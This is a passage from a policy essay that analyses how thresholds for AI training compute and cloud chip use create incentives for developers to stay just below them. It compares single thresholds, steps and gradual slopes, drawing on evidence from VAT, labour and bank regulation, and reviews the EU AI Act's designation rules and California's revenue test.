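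Dean Ball, a policy analyst who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, has argued that decentralised training will undermine compute thresholds. If developers learn to train large models on chips scattered around the world, regulators will no longer be able to find them by watching a few large data centres. Early decentralised runs were small. In November 2024 Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, which it trained on machines on three continents using less than 10^23 FLOP, under a hundredth of the European threshold. But if better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, decentralised runs could cause trouble without matching the largest runs in size.

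backslashN draws a similar conclusion from Anthropic's figures. Proposals for international agreements often rely on inspectors monitoring large clusters of chips, on the assumption that smaller ones cannot produce dangerous models. If leading models need less compute than people thought, smaller and unmonitored clusters become a concern sooner. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and his own guesses still put a model like Fable 5.0 at about 10^26.

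Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the best case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They propose using compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to decide which safety measures a developer must take. Outsiders can check compute to some extent, and a developer can hardly reduce it without making the model worse. Compute is also known early, before the model exists and its abilities can be tested.

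Hooker's evidence is a weaker objection to using compute only as a filter. A filter that misses some dangerous models can still be worth having if nothing better is available at that stage, although Anthropic's figures suggest that a filter at 10^26 now misses too many. This limited use should also reduce avoidance. If crossing the threshold triggers only a notification and a short review, the compliance burden is small and few developers will shrink a run to escape it. The incentive to do so grows when the threshold also triggers audits, delays and liability.

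Anthropic's position falls between the two sides. McCandlish still regards compute as an important basis for AI development, but wants rules to also consider a model's actual capabilities and how fast AI accelerates research. The Anthropic framework keeps the 10^25 threshold for now and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later. Shrinking a run would not help a developer avoid a capability threshold if the smaller model could do the same things. But the developer would not know until after training whether the model had crossed the threshold, so a rule based on capabilities alone could not require precautions during the run.

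## Comparing a single threshold, several steps and a gradual slope

A regulator can reduce the incentive to stay below a threshold by imposing the duties in several steps or raising them gradually with size. The earlier example shows how much this helps. There, a run at the threshold T costs $50 million, the full duties cost $2 million, and developers would train 40 models a year between T and 10T, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

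### The same $2 million on three schedules

With a single threshold at T, developers that want to use between T and about 1.30T of compute shrink their runs to T, so four or five of the 40 models end up there.

Suppose the regulator instead divides the duties into four steps of $0.5 million, at T, 2T, 4T and 8T. A developer that wants a run x times the size of a step can reduce it to the size of the step. By the earlier formula, this costs the developer (x ln x − x + 1) times the price of a run at that step, and it will do so if that is less than $0.5 million. The price of a run doubles from each step to the next, so the same $0.5 million leads developers to reduce their runs over a narrower range of x each time.

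| Step | Price of a run at the step | $0.5 million as a share of that price | Developers that drop back |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | $50 million | 1% | Those wanting up to 14% more |
| 2T | $100 million | 0.5% | Those wanting up to 10% more |
| 4T | $200 million | 0.25% | Those wanting up to 7% more |
| 8T | $400 million | 0.125% | Those wanting up to 5% more |

Together the four bands contain about six models a year, more than the single threshold holds back, because a jump a quarter as large still deters developers across a band about half as wide. But each developer gives up less, and only two or three of the six models avoid the duties altogether. The others stay just below a higher step and are still subject to the duties of the lower steps.

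On a slope, the duties might rise evenly from nothing at T to $2 million at 10T. The compute between those two sizes costs $450 million, so each extra dollar of compute adds 0.44 cents of duties. A developer therefore acts as if compute cost 0.44% more and plans a run about 0.4% smaller. Only developers that wanted between T and 1.0044T would stop at the threshold, which would happen about once in 13 years. A developer that wants 5T trims about $1.1 million of compute but loses only about $2,500 by doing so, because the last units of compute are worth barely more than they cost.

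| Schedule | Models a year that stop at a threshold | Developers' yearly loss from smaller runs | Yearly spending on duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 4 or 5 | $2.9 million | $71 million |
| Four steps | 6 | $1.0 million | $41 million |
| Slope | Fewer than 0.1 | Under $0.1 million | $26 million |

The four steps cut the loss by about 65%, but the last column shows that this overstates their advantage, because developers between T and 8T carry only part of the duties and the regulator gets less testing and reporting. If each step cost $0.9 million, developers would spend about as much on duties as under the single threshold. Eight models a year would then stop at a step, and the loss would be $2.4 million, only about a sixth less than under the single threshold. The slope does better in the same test, with a loss of about $0.6 million even if it rose to $5.5 million at 10T.

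Total spending on compute falls by almost the same amount under all three original schedules, between $32 million and $35 million a year. The slope spreads this reduction across all developers, so each gives up only its least valuable compute. The similarity between the totals depends on the example's assumptions that each doubling of compute adds the same value and that model sizes are spread evenly.

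Many small steps can still behave like notches. The US Gas Guzzler Tax, which buyers pay on new cars with poor fuel economy, rises by about $800 on average at each step. The steps fall between ratings that end in .4 and .5, so a carmaker gains a lot by raising a rating from 18.4 to 18.5 miles per gallon and nothing by raising it from 18.0 to 18.1. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, reports that he and Sallee found cars clustered on the low-tax side of such steps, where the reward averages $4,720 for each extra mile per gallon, although the benefit to the public justifies only $800. They estimated that the improvements cost more than they were worth to society.

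### Which duties can rise gradually

The calculation assumes that a regulator can divide the duties into pieces of any size, but many duties, such as registering or getting a licence, can't be divided. Slemrod calls notches "inevitable" for such duties. One of his examples is a detailed tax schedule that US corporations must file if they have more than $10 million in assets.

Under American rules, listed companies with a float below $75 million had 10 more days to file quarterly reports and 15 more to file annual ones, according to *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021), an early summary of the study by Ewens and his co-authors. A regulator could have varied those deadlines gradually with size, but not the requirement to hire an outside auditor.

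A prohibition is the hardest duty to phase in gradually. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) collects proposals for international AI agreements, three of which set two limits on training compute. Above the lower limit, a developer needs a licence or monitoring, and above the higher one, training is forbidden. The higher limit is a hundred times the lower in all three, and two of them set the limits at 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. These schedules have only two steps, and every developer that wants to use more compute than the second allows has to stop there.

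For compute tiers, four features of a duty can rise with size:

- *Frequency of reports.* A developer just above the threshold might report once a year, and one at ten times the threshold every month.
- *Depth of checks.* An evaluator might spend a few days on a small model and several months on the largest.
- *Share of runs reviewed.* The regulator can pick runs at random and raise the chance of selection with size.
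- *Time allowed to comply.* A smaller developer might have 60 days to answer questions and a larger one ten.

Random selection is the most useful of these because it turns a yes-or-no duty into a gradual one. In the earlier example, evaluations and an audit cost $700,000. With a 10% chance of selection, a developer would pay $70,000 on average. But a selected developer would still pay the full $700,000, and a small company may fear that risk more than a certain $70,000 bill. The regulator could pay part of the cost.

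Some duties will still begin at the threshold, and even small ones cause clustering. If the $300,000 of paperwork in the example starts at T and the other $1.7 million rises gradually, the jump in cost at T is 85% smaller. Developers wanting up to about 11% more compute than T would still cut back to stay below it, compared with 30% when all the costs start at T. Even a $50,000 filing would deter those wanting up to about 4.5% more. A regulator that wants little clustering therefore has to make the first duty very cheap as well as move the expensive duties further up.

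### Why a slope does not stop splitting

Jerusalem's property tax shows how people can still gain by splitting under a gradual slope. In 2010, in one zone of the city, the yearly tax was 40.68 shekels per square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 for larger ones, with the higher rate applying to the whole flat. Slemrod repeats an anecdote that some people buy two smaller adjacent flats and knock down the wall between them.

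With a combined 200 square metres, the two flats would cost 2,804 shekels less a year than one large flat. If the higher rate applied only to the space beyond 120 square metres, the jump would disappear, but the two flats would still cost 1,122 shekels less because each would get its own 120 square metres at the lower rate.

The compute slope has the same weakness because the first T of every run is free of duties. Each extra part exempts another T from the charge and saves the developer about $222,000, or 0.44% of $50 million. A developer that wants 2T would save $2 million by splitting the run in two under the single threshold, but only $222,000 under the slope. A developer that wants 10T gains nothing from a partial split under the single threshold, because two runs of 5T would each bear the full $2 million. Under the slope, even one extra part saves it money. An extra cloud provider cost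 $200,000 in the earlier example, so adding one to split a run would still save about $22,000.

The four steps discourage partial splitting, since the duties cost $2 million for one 10T run and $3 million for two 5T runs. In general, splitting saves less when the cost of the duties rises quickly with run size at first and then more slowly. But as long as the smallest runs are exempt, a developer that can cheaply divide its activity into enough exempt parts will avoid the duties on any schedule unless the regulator counts the parts together.

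### When a jump is worth having

Slemrod concludes that notches are worse than smooth schedules unless they are cheaper to administer or easier to notice. He draws on the economist James Mirrlees's 1971 theory of income tax, under which the best tax never takes more than a dollar from an extra dollar of income, because nobody would choose to earn a dollar that left them poorer. A notch leaves people just above it poorer than if they had stayed just below it. *Energy Tax Exemptions and Industrial Production* (Gerster and Lamp, 2024) found that an exemption from an electricity tax in German industry increased electricity use more when it had a notch than when it did not.

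The best-known argument for notches comes from a 1985 article by Blinder and Rosen, which Slemrod discusses. Suppose a government wants to encourage charitable giving, and someone would give $900 a year without any incentive. A 10% subsidy on a gift of $1,000 costs the government $100, and $90 of that rewards giving that would have happened anyway. A $20 bonus for reaching $1,000 costs a fifth as much and doubles the reward for the last $100 from $10 to $20. A notch can therefore be a cheap way to move people to a particular point. That helps a regulator that wants runs to stop at T, but the usual purpose of a compute tier is to observe large runs rather than prevent them.

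A fixed compliance cost weighs more heavily on a small firm than on a large one. Brock and Evans (1985) showed in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* that lighter rules for smaller firms can therefore be *Pareto-superior*, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI by calling for burdens that organisations have the resources to bear.

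Brock and Evans assume an easier problem than real regulators face. Kaplow points out that their "regulations" are taxes on output, and that their government can observe how productive each firm is. In AI, such a regulator would know that a developer had wanted to train at 1.3T and could apply the duties even if it shrank its run to T. A real regulator sees only the run, so if it spares small firms, it has to accept that some developers will shrink their runs.

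Kaplow's analysis weakens a common argument for a high threshold, that expensive duties should fall on fewer firms. If the regulator raises the threshold slightly, the marginal buncher shrinks its run to stay below it. The developer saves $2 million in duties but loses $2 million because its run is smaller, so it gains nothing overall. The risk to everyone else changes, because the smaller run is now exempt from the rules. Developers already at the threshold gain because they can train slightly larger models, but those models are exempt too. Kaplow finds that higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a higher exemption, and that the best exemption can be zero however high those costs are.

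Kaplow also finds that firms may shrink too little, since the public can be better off with a smaller, unregulated run than a larger, regulated one. In his model, the government can fix this by taxing the output of regulated and exempt firms at different rates, each equal to the harm that a unit of output causes. Firms could then choose whether to accept the rules. For compute, this would mean a fee per FLOP, with a lower rate for developers that submit to testing. But Kaplow assumes that the harm per unit is constant and that the regulator knows it. Nobody knows the harm per FLOP, and the danger may appear suddenly with a new capability, so his result is more useful as a warning against simple rules of thumb than as a formula for the fee.

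### Simplicity against smoothness

A single threshold is easy to state and easy for a court to apply. Most developers are far enough from it to ignore the details of measurement. Under a slope, every developer above T needs an exact total, which is hard to get right.

The errors cost less under a slope, however. A 10% disagreement between a developer and a regulator about the size of a run may be worth $2 million near a single threshold, but it is worth about $111,000 for a run of 5T on the slope. Slemrod compares the two cases to grading. When a professor gives marks out of 100, every student has something to gain by complaining, whereas with letter grades only those near a boundary do, but they complain harder. A regulator with few staff might prefer a handful of serious disputes to dozens of small ones.

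Slopes can also be harder to understand, though experience with taxes suggests that people cope with them. Since 2004, German income tax rates have risen continuously over some ranges of income. In 2010, the rate on an extra euro rose from 14% at an income of about €8,000 to 24% at about €13,500. Some economists think electronic filing makes such slopes easier to handle. People also misread ordinary tax brackets. Slemrod estimates that at least half of his undergraduates start his course believing that crossing into a higher bracket raises the tax on all their income, and that about a quarter still believe it at the end.

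For training runs, a reasonable compromise is to require a cheap notification at a fixed threshold and phase in the expensive duties above it. A developer trains few large models a year, so its lawyers can easily follow several fixed steps. Cloud providers already meter their customers by the hour, so software can apply a gradual slope to thousands of customers at almost no cost.

### A sample schedule for cloud customers

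The schedule below is illustrative, and its numbers would need testing. It is based on the largest group of connected chips that a customer reserves, which is harder to divide among providers than total use. President Biden's 2023 order also used cluster size, setting a reporting threshold for cloud providers at 10^20 operations per second for clusters with fast connections, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). That is about 100,000 H100s, far more than a three-month run of 10^26 FLOP needs.

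The sample starts at 320 H100s or their equivalent, which could perform about 10^24 FLOP in three months at 40% of their top speed. The corresponding numbers are 3,200 for the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 32,000 for the American threshold of 10^26.

| Duty | Form | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Provider reports each customer's total compute | Same for everyone | Twice a year, from the first chip |
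| Provider checks identity, owners and source of payment | Step | At 320 chips, with a yearly renewal |
| Provider reviews what the chips are for | Slope | Chance of review rises from 0% at 320 chips to 50% at 3,200 and 100% at 32,000 |
| Customer answers the provider's questions | Slope | Within 30 days at 320 chips, falling to 5 days at 32,000 |
| Customer notifies the regulator before training starts | Step | At 3,200 chips |
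| Independent auditor examines the customer's use | Slope | Chance of audit rises from 0% at 3,200 chips to 100% at 32,000 |

The two steps are cheap relative to the compute. Renting 320 chips for three months costs about $1.4 million. If the identity check cost the customer $1,000, only customers that wanted up to about 4% more than 320 chips would stay below 320 to avoid it. Opening an account with another provider would probably cost more than the check. If the notification at 3,200 chips cost $20,000, customers that wanted up to about 5% more would stay below 3,200.

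Under the slopes, the chance of facing an expensive duty rises gradually with size, so these duties cause little clustering. If a review cost the customer $50,000, the rising chance of one would add about 0.8% to the price of each additional chip just above 320. An audit costing $700,000 would add about 2.2% just above 3,200. Both chances rise with the logarithm of size, fastest at first, which discourages partial splitting. A customer with 32,000 chips is certain to have one audit, but if it split into two customers with 16,000 chips, each would have a 70% chance of an audit, for an average of 1.4 audits between them.

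*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes the twice-yearly report as a way to enforce limits on certain restricted customers. The provider calculates usage by multiplying a chip's top speed by the share of that speed the customer used, the number of seconds and the number of chips. Extending the report to every customer removes any reason to stay small to avoid it. It would also reveal a customer that used 300 chips for several years instead of 3,000 for a few months.

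Customers could still divide their work among providers or subsidiaries. *Near-Term Verification Methods* therefore calls for a platform where providers share information. Without one, a regulator would have to match the reports itself. Subsidiaries are easier to handle, because a provider that checks ownership can count companies with the same parent as one customer.

The schedule would apply alongside the US export rule on remote access, which requires a licence at a single threshold, equivalent to about 750 H100s. The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide system of tiers. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of counting linked data centres key subjects to address.

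## What happened when other regulators smoothed a threshold

In the comparison of three schedules, a slope almost eliminated clustering because every duty rose gradually with size. Real regulators have usually smoothed some duties and let others begin all at once. Finland's value-added tax (VAT) is an informative case because the government phased in the tax and cut the paperwork in different years.

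### Finland phased in the tax before it cut the paperwork

A Finnish business adds VAT to its prices, subtracts the VAT it paid to suppliers, and sends the difference to the tax authority. From 1995 to 2015, businesses with annual sales below €8,500 were exempt. In *Compliance costs vs. tax incentives*, Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen (2019) asked why so many businesses stayed just below the threshold. They used the tax records of all Finnish firms and their owners from 2000 to 2013, described in a working version, *The Effects of Size-Based Regulation on Small Firms* (2016). About 90% of the firms near the threshold had a single owner, and more than half of the owners had a taxable income below €10,000. The cluster of firms just below the threshold was large and included every type of firm, but clustering was strongest among sole proprietors and service businesses.

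Until 2004 the tax was a notch. A firm with sales of €10,000 and no deductible purchases owed 22% of the whole amount, or €2,200. In 2004 the government introduced a relief under which the average rate rose gradually from zero at €8,500 to the full 22% at €20,000, and a year later it raised the upper limit to €22,500. The same firm's bill fell to about €250. Because the average rate still rose to 22% over a short range, the tax took 13 cents of each extra euro just above the threshold and 57 cents near the top of the range.

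The cluster did not shrink. It also did not change among hairdressers relative to beauty salons when the VAT rate for hairdressers fell from 22% to 8% between 2007 and 2011 and the rate for beauty salons stayed the same. If the tax had caused the clustering, firms would have had to suddenly become more than four times as sensitive to it in 2004, which Harju and colleagues consider implausible.

The relief did not reduce the compliance work that began at €8,500. A firm above the threshold had to file VAT reports every month, show the tax separately on every receipt and invoice, and learn the rules. In 2010 the government let firms with sales below €25,000 report once a year and claim the relief by ticking a box on the ordinary VAT form instead of filing a separate one. The cluster of firms just below the threshold then shrank sharply. Harju and his co-authors estimate that VAT reporting cost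 about €1,600 a year, which is 19% of sales for a firm at the threshold.

The two changes in 2010 happened at the same time, which makes the result harder to interpret. In an earlier draft, Harju and colleagues report that the share of firms claiming the relief jumped that year. Many firms had therefore not been claiming it, so the 2004 reform had changed nothing for them. Part of the drop in 2010 could be a delayed response to the tax relief. The hairdressers are evidence against this, since firms do not have to claim a lower rate. Either way, the paperwork was the obstacle, because it took time and kept some firms from the relief. *VAT turnover threshold keeps firms small*, from VATT, the Finnish research institute where the study began, recommends granting the relief automatically.

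The result also does not fit the earlier formula well. For the firm with sales of €10,000, the combined cost of tax and paperwork fell from about €3,800 to €1,850 in 2004. The formula predicts that halving the cost of crossing the threshold will narrow the range of firms that hold back by about 30%. The range did not visibly narrow, so small-business owners seem to react to some costs much more than to others of the same size.

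Finnish owners appear to have limited their actual sales to stay below the VAT threshold. The study found no sign that they split their firms and no clear sign that they under-reported sales. From 2005 to 2013, firms just below the threshold did not grow on average, while similar firms in Sweden, which had no VAT threshold, grew by 10% to 15% a year.

### Japan removed its phase-in

Japan did the opposite and removed a phase-in. It introduced VAT in April 1989 at 3%, exempted businesses with sales up to 30 million yen, and phased in the tax above that with a deduction that shrank as sales rose. In April 1997 it raised the rate to 5% and abolished the deduction, so the kink at 30 million yen became a notch.

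Suzuki and Kawakubo (2021), in *Are SMEs Avoiding Compliance Costs?*, used a census of manufacturers to measure the cluster before and after, treating the value of goods shipped as taxable sales. The table gives the excess number of firms just below 30 million yen, divided by the number they would expect in an average band half a million yen wide.

| Years | Tax above 30 million yen | Excess mass |
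|---|---|---|
| 1986–1987 | None yet | 0.43 |
| 1989–1991 | 3%, phased in up to 60 million yen | 1.40 |
| 1992–1994 | 3%, phased in up to 50 million yen | 1.24 |
| 1997–1999 | 5%, with no phase-in | 1.21 |
| 2004–2006 | Threshold moved to 10 million yen | 0.50 |

The larger jump in tax after 1997 did not enlarge the cluster. Suzuki and Kawakubo estimate that complying with VAT cost firms about 13% of their value added (sales minus purchases). For a typical firm at the threshold, that is about 1.4 million yen a year, compared with roughly half a million yen of tax at the 5% rate.

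The margins of error are wide enough that the cluster could have grown by almost half in 1997 without the study detecting it. Manufacturers also clustered below 30 million yen before the tax existed, probably because people filling in a survey like round numbers. Suzuki and Kawakubo corrected for this, but the figure of 0.43 suggests that the correction was incomplete and that about a third of the later cluster was unrelated to VAT. Still, Finland removed a jump in tax and Japan created one, and neither change moved the cluster in the direction expected from the tax alone.

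### France delayed the duties by five years

The Finnish relief and the Japanese deduction were phase-ins by size, under which a firm slightly above the threshold owed a little and a larger one owed more. France chose a phase-in over time, under which a firm that stays above the threshold owes everything after a delay. Since January 2020, a company takes on many of the duties linked to staff numbers only after five consecutive years at or above the threshold. One full calendar year below it cancels the duties and resets the count.

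Delaying the duties lowers the cost of crossing a threshold but does not remove the jump in cost. Suppose a company expects to stay above 50 employees permanently and discounts future costs by 8% a year. A five-year delay reduces the present cost of the duties by about a third. By the earlier square-root rule, the range of firms that limit their size to avoid the duties would narrow by less than a fifth.

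The same law also made the jump at 50 larger by raising the threshold for several duties, including written workplace rules and a contribution to a housing fund, from 20 employees to 50. The reform only partly covered other duties. The labour code's own method of counting staff still determines when a company must set up the staff committee that replaced the works council.

Mikayelyan and colleagues looked in payroll data for a response to the reform. The surplus of firms with 30 to 49 employees rose from about 4,550 in 2019 to 4,790 in 2022. Among firms with 46 to 49 employees, the share that reached 50 within three years rose from 39% in 2015–2018 to 47% in 2019–2022. But the share of firms with 86 to 89 employees that reached 90 also rose, from 49% to 59%, so a strong job market explains the increase better than the reform does.

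The evaluation ends too early to settle the matter, because a company that first reached 50 employees in 2020 would not take on the delayed duties before 2025. The data therefore cover only years in which crossing the threshold placed little burden on such a company. If the duties had been holding many firms back, those years should have brought a burst of growth past 50. The lack of one suggests that the threshold held back few firms, that owners were looking ahead to when the delayed duties would take effect, or that they cared most about the duties the law did not delay.

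Opposition deputies had predicted a different problem. In an amendment filed at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, they proposed cutting the period from five years to three, arguing that such a long period, combined with the reset, would encourage companies to plan their avoidance over several years. A company could spend four years at 60 employees and one at 49, then start again, and never take on the delayed duties. A company already subject to those duties could escape them for at least five years by spending one year at 49.

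Nothing in the data to 2022 shows companies doing this, and shedding 11 workers every fifth year would be expensive. The French researchers also found no sign that companies near 50 employees set up subsidiaries, replaced workers with machines or hired more apprentices, who don't count towards the threshold. Subsidiaries may be unattractive because courts can treat linked companies as a single unit and add up their staff. The researchers lacked the data to test subcontracting, but an earlier study they cite found that industrial firms used it to avoid staff thresholds between 1984 and 2003.

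Japan's VAT exemption also had a delay, since a business's sales two years earlier determine whether it owes VAT this year. Firms still clustered below the 30 million yen threshold. New companies had no sales record, so they paid no VAT for their first two years, which rewarded owners for starting another company. From April 1997 the government taxed new companies with at least 10 million yen of capital from their first year. It also ended the exemption for new companies that a large parent controls.

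### US banks moved from one cutoff to categories

After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress told the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for bank groups with at least $50 billion in assets. It later raised this cutoff to $250 billion and let the Fed apply some standards from $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed and two other agencies replaced the single cutoff with four categories. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) sets them out:

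- Category IV starts at $100 billion in assets.
- Category III starts at $250 billion, or at $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding (money borrowed briefly from large investors), nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure.
- Category II starts at $700 billion in assets, or at $75 billion in cross-border activity.
- Category I contains the banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system.

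The categories smooth the rules in steps, as in the compute example. They also use several measures, so a bank that keeps its assets below $250 billion can still enter Category III through its funding. This makes it harder to avoid the rules by limiting size alone, but it gives banks more measures to manage. There are too few banks of this size for a bunching test at any one boundary to detect much, so the categories provide little evidence on whether steps reduce avoidance.

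Banks have tried to move the thresholds. Bautzer (2026) reports in *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* that they hope regulators will link the thresholds to economic growth. Walker (2026) calculates in *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* that a proposed update could ease requirements for six banks, with American Express and Deutsche Bank's US arm among those that would gain most.

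### The largest banks trim their December figures

Category I banks also face a surcharge schedule with many more steps. Each must hold extra capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, based on a score built from measures such as total size, derivatives and links with other financial firms. The surcharge is 1% of risk-weighted assets for scores of 130 to 229 and rises by half a percentage point for each further 100 points, with larger steps at the top of the international scale. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would need another $5 billion of capital if its score rose from 229 to 230.

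A US bank's surcharge depends only on its year-end score, according to *G-Sib regime*, an article from the trade publication Risk.net. A bank can therefore lower its surcharge by cutting back for a few weeks in winter. US banks cut the face value of their privately traded derivatives more than any other measure. The ECB (2023), the euro area's central bank, reviewed studies that estimated scores at other times of year and found that year-end scores are 6 to 20 points lower. It linked the behaviour to the width of the bands, since a bank just above the edge of a band can save a great deal by reducing its score slightly.

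The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest US banks, disputes this. In *GSIB scores and window dressing*, it looked at US data from 2018 to 2023 and found no "clear, compelling, and incontrovertible case" that its members trim systematically. A regulator needs much less proof than that to change how it measures banks, and the change would cost the Forum's members money.

Evidence that banks stay smaller all year is weak. Migueis and Peirce (2025), in *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk*, studied 40 large banks worldwide from 2013 to 2021 to test whether those within about 5% of the next band then expanded their risky activities more slowly. Holdings of tradable securities grew 18.7 percentage points less at such banks, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when they changed the method. They also tested 12 activities, so there was nearly an even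 chance that at least one would appear significant by luck.

A bank that trims every December would be hard to detect by comparing one year-end with the next, as the study did. The study's results are therefore consistent with the research on year-end trimming, which it also summarises. Banks seem to have changed the measured number more than the business behind it, much as French employers did on their tax forms.

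In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed narrower bands, with the surcharge rising in steps of 0.1 percentage point instead of 0.5, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*. Banks would report certain measures as averages over the year instead of on a single date. The proposal would also cut the average surcharge from 2.7% to 2.3%, so if banks trimmed less afterwards, the lower surcharge could be part of the reason.

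Narrower bands alone would not make trimming less rewarding on average. Under the current bands, a bank that trims 10 points has a one-in-ten chance of dropping into a lower band and saving 0.5 percentage points, an average saving of 0.05. If the surcharge rose by 0.1 for every 20 points, the bank would have a one-in-two chance of saving 0.1, which is the same average. Narrower bands would replace the large saving available to banks near an edge with small savings available to more banks. Averaging over the year does more to discourage trimming, because a bank would have to cut back all year to get the same reduction.

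The rule was still pending on 1 December 2026, when Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected to finalise it shortly but gave no date (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reports that six US banks face higher surcharges at home than under the international standard, and that the gap is the widest on record.

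### What carries over to compute tiers

Paperwork also affects AI developers, but less than it affected the Finnish firms. Reporting cost a Finnish firm at the threshold 19% of its sales. In the earlier compute example, paperwork cost $300,000, or about 2% of the price of a run at the European threshold. An AI company also has staff to fill in forms, whereas a self-employed hairdresser does it after work. The $300,000 alone would still lead developers to shrink runs of up to about 1.21 times the European threshold. If the regulator cut the cost to $25,000, for example by asking for one report instead of twelve, developers would shrink only runs of up to about 1.06 times the threshold.

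Relief should also be automatic. If small developers have to apply for lighter duties, some won't know they qualify, and the threshold will deter them as if the lighter duties did not exist.

A phase-in also needs to cover a wide range. Finland's phase-in ended at less than three times the threshold, so the tax on each extra euro became very high. In the compute example, phasing in the $2 million of duties between T and 1.5T would add 8% to the price of each extra unit of compute, compared with 0.44% between T and 10T.

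Developers can't avoid a training-compute threshold by trimming at year-end, because training compute is a running total with no measurement date. A cloud customer could avoid one by trimming if its tier depended on how many chips it held on a particular day. Using a yearly average, as the Fed does, would create a different gap. A customer that reserved 3,200 chips for three months and none for the rest of the year would average 800, although it had used enough compute to reach the European threshold. The sample schedule avoids this gap by counting the largest group of connected chips a customer reserves.

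A phase-in over time suits compute thresholds least. Duties such as testing a model are most useful around its release, so a delay of several years would amount to an exemption. The largest training runs also grow too fast for a long delay. At the 4.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates, a developer's runs would be about 20 times larger after a two-year delay.

Short delays make more sense for cloud customers, whose use can rise for a month and fall again. A provider could wait until a customer had stayed above a tier's threshold for three months before starting expensive checks. Notification should not wait, because a training run can finish in that time. The French reset would be a mistake here because a cloud customer could restart the count by moving its work to another provider for a few weeks, whereas a French company has to dismiss workers to restart its five years.

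## Exceptions, designations and updates that change the incentive at a threshold

Steps and slopes divide the duties into smaller pieces. A regulator can also keep the duties whole but exempt some developers above the threshold and cover some below it. Developers then gain less by staying just below the threshold.

### Contesting the presumption above 10^25

Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these by comparison with the most advanced models, as the Center for Data Innovation points out, so the figure of 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption. Articles 51 and 52 set out what happens next:

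1. The developer notifies the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. With the notification, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. Article 52 sets no deadline for its answer. If it rejects the argument, the model counts as one with systemic risk.

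The developer carries the burden of proof, and the word "exceptionally" suggests that few should succeed. Success is also getting harder because some leading models now use less than 10^26 operations, so a model trained with a few times 10^25 is no longer obviously behind them. The procedure also gives a developer an incentive to make its model look weak, but its advertising aims to make the model look strong, and the Commission can compare the two.

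### Designation below 10^25

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Under Annex XIII, the Commission must consider the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

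Designation can reach models that a compute threshold misses. For example, a developer can use *distillation* to train a small model to imitate a large one, reproducing much of its behaviour with far less compute. New York's law originally covered distilled models by name, but the March 2026 amendments removed them.

Both devices narrow the gap between a developer's chance of facing the duties just above the threshold and its chance just below it. The table uses the earlier invented example, in which the duties cost $2 million and a run at the threshold T costs $50 million. The added assumptions are that contesting the presumption costs $200,000 and succeeds half the time, and that the Commission designates 30% of models just below T.

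| Rule | Expected saving from staying below | Largest run the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Plain threshold | $2 million | 1.30T |
| Threshold with designation | $1.4 million | 1.25T |
| Threshold with rebuttal | $1.2 million | 1.23T |
| Threshold with both | $0.6 million | 1.16T |

If the chance of coverage were the same on both sides of the threshold, the only reason to stay below it would be to avoid the cost of contesting coverage. Designation has this effect only if developers expect the Commission to use it. Designation also requires information about models below the threshold, and the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 helps because it already brings their developers under the Act. Since August 2026 the AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, has been able to request documents and obtain access to models for evaluation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

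### California's revenue test

California's SB 53 applies its full duties only to developers that have crossed 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, according to the law firm O'Melveny. A developer that meets only the compute condition publishes a simpler transparency report, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, and still has to report critical safety incidents.

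Lighter duties make crossing the compute threshold cheaper for a small developer. If they cost $200,000 instead of $2 million, the developer would give up only runs between the American threshold and about 1.05 times that level, rather than up to 1.17 times.

A $500 million revenue threshold also gives companies a second limit to stay under. Suppose a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. To avoid duties that cost $2 million, it would forgo at most $10 million of sales, so only companies whose revenue would otherwise fall between $500 million and $510 million have a reason to hold back. A company whose revenue doubles every year passes through that range in about ten days. Delaying sales costs less than forgoing them, and starting a contract in January instead of December could keep a company below the threshold for another year.

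The larger weakness is that a developer owes the heavier duties only if it meets both conditions. A laboratory funded by investors rather than revenue could train far above 10^26 operations and owe only the lighter duties. Anthropic's proposed federal framework would close this gap with an alternative test based on research spending.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in went unreported in California

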